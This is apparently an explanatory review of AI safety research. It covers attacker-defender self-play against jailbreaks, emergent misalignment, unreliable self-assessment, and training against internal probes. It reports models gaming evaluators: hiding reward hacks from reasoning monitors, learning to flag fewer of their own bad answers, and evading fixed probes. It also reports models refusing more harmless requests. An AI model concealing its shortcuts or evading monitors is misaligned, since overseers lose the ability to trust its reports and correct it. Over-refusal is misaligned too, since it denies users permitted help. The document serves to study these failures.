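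Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game. They assume that a plain refusal earns the defender a reward of zero and that the game is at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, it would receive a negative reward. The attacker would use that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing it, so the two wouldn't be at equilibrium. Every answer at equilibrium must therefore be safe according to the evaluator. Real training may never reach this state, and the proof doesn't cover harm that the evaluator fails to recognize.

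The team also trained a defender alone on a fixed set of attacks to find out what the attacker adds. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column gives the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the Qwen model's answer to one from GPT-4o.

| Version | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
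|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Defender alone | 51% | 98% | 23% |
| Self-play | 27% | 96% | 21% |
| Defender alone, plus ordinary examples | 51% | 99% | 36% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37% | 97% | 38% |

Self-play produced a stronger defender than training on fixed attacks, whether or not training also included ordinary examples. The test requests came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting prompts for training. On a different test set, WildGuardTest, adding self-play to the version with ordinary examples lowered attack success from 12% to 8%. On a third test set, DAN, self-play made almost no difference.

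Self-play on its own made the model much worse at ordinary conversation. Learning to attack probably wasn't the main cause, because the defender trained alone declined almost as much. The reasoning format is a more likely cause, because a self-play version without private reasoning kept its original quality. Mixing in 30,000 examples with answers from the original model also prevented the decline for Qwen, but Llama-3.1-8B still fell from 25% to 21%.

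These gains don't seem to come only from satisfying WildGuard. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier as the evaluator, it still scored better on WildGuard than the original model. In a test with an automated attacker that refines its prompts, attack success against the 14B model fell from 22% to 11%, as scored by a third judge.

### Do the two roles interfere?

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker, defender and evaluator as three separate copies of one model. They write that training a single copy to attack "is likely to degrade its safety-oriented behavior" and that training it to defend may weaken its attacks, but they didn't test this.

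La Malfa and colleagues measured one way it could happen, through conflicting gradients. A gradient is a list of changes to the weights, one number per weight, that would most quickly increase a reward. The gradients of two rewards conflict when they call for opposing changes.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The attack reward calls for the change (3, 1) and the defense reward calls for (−2, 1). Applying both gives (1, 2), because the changes to the first weight mostly cancel. For a small step, the effect of a change on the defense reward is proportional to the product of that change and the defense gradient, added up over the weights:

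- **The defender's own change:** (−2 × −2) + (1 × 1) = 5
- **The attacker's change:** (3 × −2) + (1 × 1) = −5

The total is 0, so the attacker's update has cancelled the defender's progress. The attacker still gains 5, half of the 10 it would have gained alone.

Developers can avoid this collision by giving each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the main model frozen. The attacker's update of (3, 1) then changes only the attacker's weights, and the defender keeps its full gain of 5. The roles still affect each other, because a better attacker gives the defender harder prompts, but for very small steps neither update undoes the other.

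The researchers computed both gradients for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. The similarity is about −0.7 in the two-weight example, but in the real model, with shared weights, it averaged only −0.01 over 250 conversations about harmful goals. That average is about three times as large as would typically occur by chance, and the similarity was negative in 66% of the conversations, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With separate adapters, the average was indistinguishable from zero.

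The conflict is therefore real but small. If the two gradients are equally large, a similarity of −0.01 reduces the defender's gain from each step by about 1%. The size of the conflict also depends on how training assigns credit. When the team used only the evaluator's final verdict as the reward, the similarity was −0.057, which would reduce the gain by about 6%. They measured the shared-weight conflict in the original model, so it could be larger after many rounds of self-play.

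La Malfa and colleagues compared gradients, whereas Wang and colleagues compared finished models by repeating Safety Self-Play with the attacker and defender as two independent models. The shared-weight version performed better. The table shows the average success rate of the six attacks against the defender.

| Model | One model in both roles | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 6.2% |
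| Llama3-8B | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral3-8B | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.5% | 11.3% |

Learning to write attacks may help a model recognize them. One of La Malfa and colleagues' control measurements fits this idea. When they ignored the rewards and computed the gradients that would make each role's text more likely, the two roles' gradients had a positive similarity of 0.059. The two tasks seem to share something that opposing rewards partly cancel. But a shared model receives updates from both roles, so it may simply have had more training than the separate defender.

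On this evidence, sharing weights between attacker and defender doesn't seem to make a model worse at resisting attacks, though the only direct comparison covers four small models. That comparison also tested only resistance to attacks, and Tan and colleagues' concern about safety-oriented behavior is broader.

### Keeping the attacker separate

Designs with a separate attacker have also produced stronger defenders. In TriPlay-RL, the three copies take turns learning. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public test and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. Its scores on reasoning, coding and instruction-following tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

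La Malfa and colleagues trained adapters on attacks that unfold over several messages. For Qwen3.6, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 15% to 7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 7%. For a Gemma model, attack success fell from 42% to 36% and these refusals rose from almost zero to 11%, so separating the roles doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also uses separate adapters. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and safety and helpfulness count equally. The researchers keep the defender as it was when the attacker stopped improving, because further training could fit the defender too closely to one attacker's usual attacks.

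*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which uses two models with no shared weights and also changes the attacker's goal. The attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. If it were rewarded whenever the defender did badly, it could win by making the defender write gibberish. The evaluator picks the better of two answers instead of giving a score, because Paulus and colleagues expect comparisons to be more reliable.

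They report that the Qwen2.5-7B defender became more resistant to attack while keeping or improving its accuracy on general tests. They also compare their system with Self-RedTeam, but the two differ in their rewards and evaluators as well as in whether the attacker and defender share weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using separate weights.

In the experiments with Llama, the standard Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so the researchers used a version without its safety training as the attacker. A developer who wants one model for both roles may therefore have to weaken its refusals before self-play can start.

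OpenAI has used separate attackers on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained against many defenders that were learning at the same time. This variety keeps the attacker from relying on one model's quirks. In each round, the attacker can try out attacks on one defender before submitting a final version. It gets no reward for attacks that break the rules, such as by editing files a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't succeed by abandoning the task.

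OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write training prompts for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model up to that point against prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of the developer or user. They also found that self-play made defenders more robust on test cases held out from training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 are separate models, so training GPT-Red to attack affects GPT-5.6 only through the prompts GPT-Red writes.

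### Does the attacking role affect ordinary use?

Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks given the right prompt "will necessarily be unsafe when used as a Defender model". Whether they are right depends on what counts as unsafe.

Results so far suggest that learning to attack doesn't make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues tested their models on plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, without any attack. After self-play with the ordinary examples, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 5.6% to 1.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 16.3% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the ordinary examples, Qwen's rate fell to 0.5% whether it trained by self-play or only as the defender.

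Anyone who can send the attacker's instruction to a released model trained in both roles could probably use it to write attacks. When Wang and colleagues gave their trained Qwen2.5-7B this instruction, its prompts succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.5% of the time and against GPT-4o 59% of the time. Jailbreak-R1, a model built for attacking, does about as well. The paper doesn't report how well the original Qwen2.5-7B does, so it's unclear how much of this ability came from self-play. If the two roles are trained as separate adapters, the developer can leave the attacker's adapter out of the product.

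None of these studies reports whether a shared model attacks or manipulates without the attacker's instruction. It might, because training on a narrow set of bad examples can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior on unrelated subjects. In self-play, however, the model also practices refusing, and this might keep the attacking behavior tied to its instruction. A test could compare a self-play model with a defender trained alone on the same ordinary tasks, including some in which misleading another AI system would help.

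### Adding the evaluator to the same model

None of these systems trains one set of weights to attack, defend and evaluate. Tan and colleagues leave that as an open question. La Malfa and colleagues come closest, because for Qwen and Gemma the evaluator is the same frozen model that the two adapters modify. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was too poor a judge for this, so they used Qwen as the evaluator instead.

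As in other training that relies on a model's verdicts, the evaluator's mistakes can change the defender. In self-play, they also distort the attacker's training. If the evaluator in Safety Self-Play gives a harmful answer a score of 1, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, so training doesn't encourage it to find others like it. Tan and colleagues also warn that repeated training may amplify an evaluator's errors. Their evaluators improved with training, but on a test with three possible verdicts, the two smaller ones still reached only 56% and 64% accuracy, while the largest reached 98%.

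A separate evaluator can cause this problem too, but the developer can still use a different model as the live filter. If the evaluator from training also serves as the filter, it will miss the same answers again. In an invented example, a model writes 100 harmful answers, and its evaluator recognizes 80 of them:

| | Harmful answers | Caught by the filter | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
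| Before self-play | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After self-play | 24 | 4 | 20 | 83% |

Self-play has removed 76 of the 80 harmful answers that the evaluator could recognize and none of the 20 that it couldn't. The unfiltered model is much safer than before, with 24 harmful answers instead of 100. But the filter now catches only 4 of them, so users still see 20, as many as at the start. A developer who relied on the old miss rate of 20% would expect only about 5 of the 24 to get through.

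This example assumes that the evaluator's judgment stays the same. If it shares weights with the attacker and defender, each update could also change its verdicts. The rewards apply only to the attacks and answers, so training wouldn't directly aim for more lenient verdicts. But if the evaluator did become more lenient as a side effect, the defense reward would rise without any answer becoming safer. To detect this, a developer could have each new version of the model judge the same set of answers and compare its verdicts with labels from people or a different model. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the evaluator would keep the standard fixed, though the copy would still miss the same problems the original did.

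## What happens to self-assessment when training changes the model

When a filter uses the same weights as the generator, every round of training changes the evaluator too. The developer may only want the model to write better code, but the same update can make the evaluator stricter, more lenient or less accurate. If the generator also gets worse, the two effects multiply. In a hypothetical example, 1% of a generator's outputs are bad and its evaluator misses 10% of those, so 0.1% of all outputs are bad and pass the filter. Training then raises the share of bad outputs to 20%. If the evaluator still missed 10% of them, 2% of all outputs would be bad and pass the filter. If it now misses half, that share rises to 10%.

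### How narrow training causes broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is a well-studied example of a generator getting worse in ways that aren't obvious from its training data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

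The usual explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its original training text, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, dominant. An assistant that keeps giving harmful advice is probably malicious, so on this account, training on such advice strengthens malicious traits in general.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components, to identify 2.1 million of them. They picked the 1,000 that became most active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened components to see what each did. Strengthening one, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Training on 200 harmless examples was also enough to remove the misalignment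 caused by training on insecure code.

If the persona explanation is complete, a model that has taken on a malicious character should also describe itself as malicious. It might approve of harmful answers too, which would make it useless as an evaluator.

### Models that misdescribe themselves

The six retrained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B described in the opening section allow a test of this. Weckauff and colleagues put them through five tests:

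- **Conduct.** Each copy answered 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful).
- **Self-rating.** Each copy rated itself in four different formats, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).
- **Choice of description.** Each copy read descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one and chose the one it resembled.
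- **Recognition.** Each copy saw its own answer next to a substitute and chose the one it would be more likely to write.
- **Score prediction.** Each copy predicted the harmfulness rating of its answer, once before writing the answer and once after seeing it.

The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice gave self-reports that matched their conduct. They chose the badly behaved AI 96% to 100% of the time, and they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 87% to 93% of the questions. Weckauff and colleagues call these copies "coherent". The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice also did harm but always chose the well-behaved AI, a pattern called "inverted".

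The self-ratings were less one-sided. The inverted copies scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A developer who knew the original score would have had some warning from these ratings, but none from only asking the model to choose between two descriptions.

Llama 3.1 70B split the same way when the team trained it on the six datasets:

| Training data | Chose the badly behaved AI | Claimed its own harmful answers | Claimed its own harmless answers |
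|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The first three figures in the last column are unreliable because those versions had very few harmless answers to test.

The recognition test is probably weak evidence of whether a model can recognize its own writing. The researchers told the original Qwen to write each substitute as the opposite of the real answer, so each pair contained one harmful text and one harmless text. The Qwen copy trained on insecure code claimed 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones. It therefore chose the harmless text in 97% of the pairs where its real answer was harmless and 86% of the pairs where its real answer was harmful. A model that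 picked whichever text fit its self-description would get much the same result.

It is unclear why some datasets produce coherent models and others inverted ones. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training strengthens the traits behind harmful conduct without strengthening those behind self-description. A preliminary look at the models' internal activity fits this idea. In each copy, the pattern that distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones was almost unrelated to the pattern that distinguished bad self-ratings from good ones.

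This was also true of the coherent copies. They may call themselves misaligned because a malicious character would say so, without drawing on knowledge of their own behavior.

### When self-reports follow the training

Two months earlier, Weckauff had co-written a study with a more hopeful conclusion, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). The researchers trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, then tried to repair the models by training them on correct versions of the same material.

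The table shows averages for the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conduct score uses the most harmful of ten answers to each question. Before any of this training, the models scored close to zero on both measures.

| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
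| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings rose when the models became harmful and fell after the repair. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between conduct and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 means the models fall in the same order on both measures.

However, the self-ratings made the repair after the trivia training look better than it was. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but based on the averages, the two smaller models' harmfulness must have fallen only from about 0.67 to about 0.56. The smaller models' self-ratings after the repair could not have averaged more than 0.21, even if the largest model rated itself at zero. A developer who used self-ratings to decide when to stop the repair would have stopped too early.

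The two studies' results are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated themselves at 0.36 on average, and the inverted Qwen copies scored 0.28 to 0.41 on a similar measure. Vaugrante and colleagues treated such a score as a sign of self-awareness because it was higher than before. Weckauff and colleagues also made the models choose between two descriptions, and a moderate rise in the self-rating didn't change which one they chose.

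Both studies looked at models after drastic changes. Even in ordinary models, self-description seems to contain little information about the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, then measured their behavior in nine sets of tests. The correlation between predicted and actual behavior was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but showing them the same questions and asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The predictions contained some information about how AI systems tend to behave, but no detectable extra information about the particular model. Training a model on a record of its own behavior improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior the model was supposed to predict.

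### Judging a text instead of a character

A self-assessment filter asks only for a verdict on a text, which a model could get right even while believing something false about itself.

Of the five tests on Qwen, only score prediction comes close to filtering, in the version where the model sees its finished answer. The copies rated their harmless answers as more harmful than GPT-4o mini did, and their harmful answers as less harmful. Seeing the answer helped only modestly compared with predicting the score in advance. The coherent and inverted copies made much the same errors, so a false self-description was not associated with noticeably worse ratings.

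The copies showed the same bias when rating one another's answers as when rating their own. The copy trained on risky financial advice rated harmless answers especially harshly, typically giving about 3 to those that GPT-4o mini had rated 1.

How much this would damage a filter depends on whether the scores still rank the answers correctly. If an evaluator gives a 4 to every answer that deserves a 5 and a 2 to every answer that deserves a 1, the filter needs only a lower threshold. If it gives most answers a 3 because it can't tell them apart, no threshold will help. In both cases the evaluator overrates harmless answers and underrates harmful ones on average, so the average errors that Weckauff and colleagues measured can't distinguish the two. They point out that the bias could be regression to the mean, and they advise caution about the persona explanation here.

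A model that has adopted a malicious persona could make the same errors because it treats harmful advice as normal. To test for this, a developer could compare the AUROC of the original and retrained models on the same labeled answers. A lower AUROC after retraining would mean that training had damaged the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

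Harmful advice is unlikely to get into a careful developer's training data, but false or surprising statements could. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on statements a model disbelieves can cause emergent misalignment even when they contain nothing harmful.

The researchers asked a model for wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then had it rewrite the answers three times to make them more wrong. Another model rated how wrong each answer was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five groups. In mathematics, the groups ranged from mostly correct solutions to nonsense. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each group.

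The more confident the original model was that the training answers were wrong, the more misaligned its retrained copy became. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the worst. General ability hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

The retrained copies gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but when given a choice between the right answer and a wrong one, they still assigned the right one a higher probability. So a filter's evaluator might still reject an error that training has taught the generator to make. The evidence from inside the model is less encouraging. As the training data became more wrong, a probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones became worse at telling that kind of wrong answer from the truth.

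A second experiment used single facts, such as the outcome of a recent news event, to imitate how developers update a model's knowledge. For each of 12 facts, the team wrote two false versions. One came from instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The instructions did not appear in the training data.

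Both versions taught the model to assert the falsehood, but the coherent story led to less misalignment than the plain assertions for 11 of the 12 facts. According to the probe, the story also changed what the model believed. With the plain assertions, the more the model still believed the true fact, the more misaligned it was (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). The researchers think the conflict between what the model says and what it believes causes the misalignment. The results are consistent with that explanation, but a correlation across 12 facts can't establish the cause, and one fact, about Pluto, didn't follow the pattern well.

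These results imply a trade-off for self-assessment. If the model comes to believe a false fact, it is less likely to give harmful answers on other subjects, but it will approve the falsehood when it acts as an evaluator. A model that still believes the truth may be able to catch the error, but is more likely to give harmful answers on other subjects.

Screening the training data would not have helped much. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data written by a model can pass a safety screen and still make another model misaligned.

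### When a verdict affects the reward

In all these studies, the model's judgment changed as a side effect of training on something else. Training puts more direct pressure on the model's judgment when that judgment helps decide the reward. In SDGO, for example, the model's judgments of its own answers determine which answers training makes more likely.

Suppose developers penalize a model whenever it flags its own answer as bad. In the invented example below, the model initially gives bad answers 20% of the time and flags 90% of them.

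| | Bad answers | Share of them flagged | Answers penalized | Bad answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| Model writes fewer bad answers | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Model flags fewer bad answers | 20% | 45% | 9% | 11% |

Both changes halve the penalty, so the reward does not favor the honest one. But the honest change halves the number of bad answers that would pass a filter, while the other makes that number more than five times as large.

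*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case from a real training run at Google, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed reward hacking 61% less, but the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

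According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start.

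By the same arithmetic, the model still mentioned about 80 shortcuts, compared with 89 at the start. That drop is much smaller than 61% because the 61% figure measures how often words related to hacking appeared. The model seems to have mentioned many shortcuts more briefly or less often and stopped mentioning others altogether.

Google also had a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase in hacking, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The run was small and not part of any production model.

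The reasoning in this case was a record of the model's work, not an assessment of it, and no system used it to decide whether to release an answer, so it wasn't a self-assessment filter. But the case shows that a model can learn to stop reporting a fault faster than it learns to stop committing it. A developer who penalizes a model for judging its own work unfavorably runs the same risk.

SDGO is less exposed to this problem because its training directly adjusts only the answers, so the verdicts could change only through the shared weights. GPT-4o's ratings also confirmed that the answers had become safer.

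### Rewarding an honest report separately

Training can remove the incentive to hide a fault by keeping the report from affecting the reward for the answer. OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model first answers and then writes a separate confession, which earns a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

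Suppose a model takes a shortcut that earns 1 point. If it loses that point by admitting the shortcut, training favors silence. If the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model keeps the point for the answer and earns another for an honest confession, so it earns more by admitting the shortcut than by hiding it. Separate rewards don't discourage the shortcut, but are meant to keep the report useful to whoever decides what to do with the answer.

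According to the same summary, the confessions omitted little of the misbehavior they were meant to report. A confession describes what the model did in one answer, so it is much closer to a filter's decision than a general self-description is. A system could withhold any answer followed by an admission of serious wrongdoing.

A filter of this kind would still have weaknesses. The reward for honesty depends on a judge that decides whether a confession is honest, and if the judge overlooks a fault, a confession that leaves it out earns the full reward. A model also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognize. Finally, a low miss rate isn't enough if the filter raises many false alarms, and some models readily confess to faults they don't have.

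Related work suggests that training in honesty can carry over to new situations. In self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted hidden objectives more often in tests designed to make them conceal those objectives.

Both methods train the weights that also generate the answers, so they could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training the honest reviewer in an adapter that the system switches off while the model writes. Training the generator further could still affect the reviewer, because the adapter works on top of the generator's weights.

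### Training against internal signals

Developers can also take the training signal from the model's internal activity rather than from what it writes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes, small classifiers that read that activity. Using a probe's output raises the same problem as using the model's own verdict, because training may change the signal without changing the model's behavior.

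The probe gives each token a score z, which is positive if the activity looks harmful or dishonest. With a single probe, the penalty for a token is

max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 2 adds a penalty of 3, a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Another training term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

The researchers first tried to make two small models less harmful, a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behavior and Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse. When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness scores on test requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' internal activity had moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but they still wrote harmful answers.

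In another version, the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model, using a fixed set of labeled texts and the model's new internal activity. This reduced harmfulness substantially with little loss of general ability. It also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one simple probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. The researchers chose the best version of each model partly by its score on these prompts, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

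They then trained new probes from scratch to test whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable inside the models. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before training. So even when a model had learned to evade a fixed probe, a new simple probe could still detect these properties.

A frozen copy of a model may still be useful as an evaluator, even though the fixed probes failed. It evaluates text, which means the same thing whichever model wrote it, whereas a probe reads internal activity, whose meaning can shift as the weights change. But a generator trained against a frozen evaluator's verdicts can still learn to write bad answers that this evaluator approves.

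The less harmful models also didn't behave as a developer would want. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one version of Llama interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The honesty training had no such effect, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent and relevant.

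The probe-trained models resisted two standard attacks better than the originals, but neither attack was designed to get around this kind of training. In earlier studies of training against probes, some models became more honest and others learned to evade the detector. The 2026 experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters. It is not yet clear whether updated probes would still work under much heavier training, which gives a model more chances to get around them.
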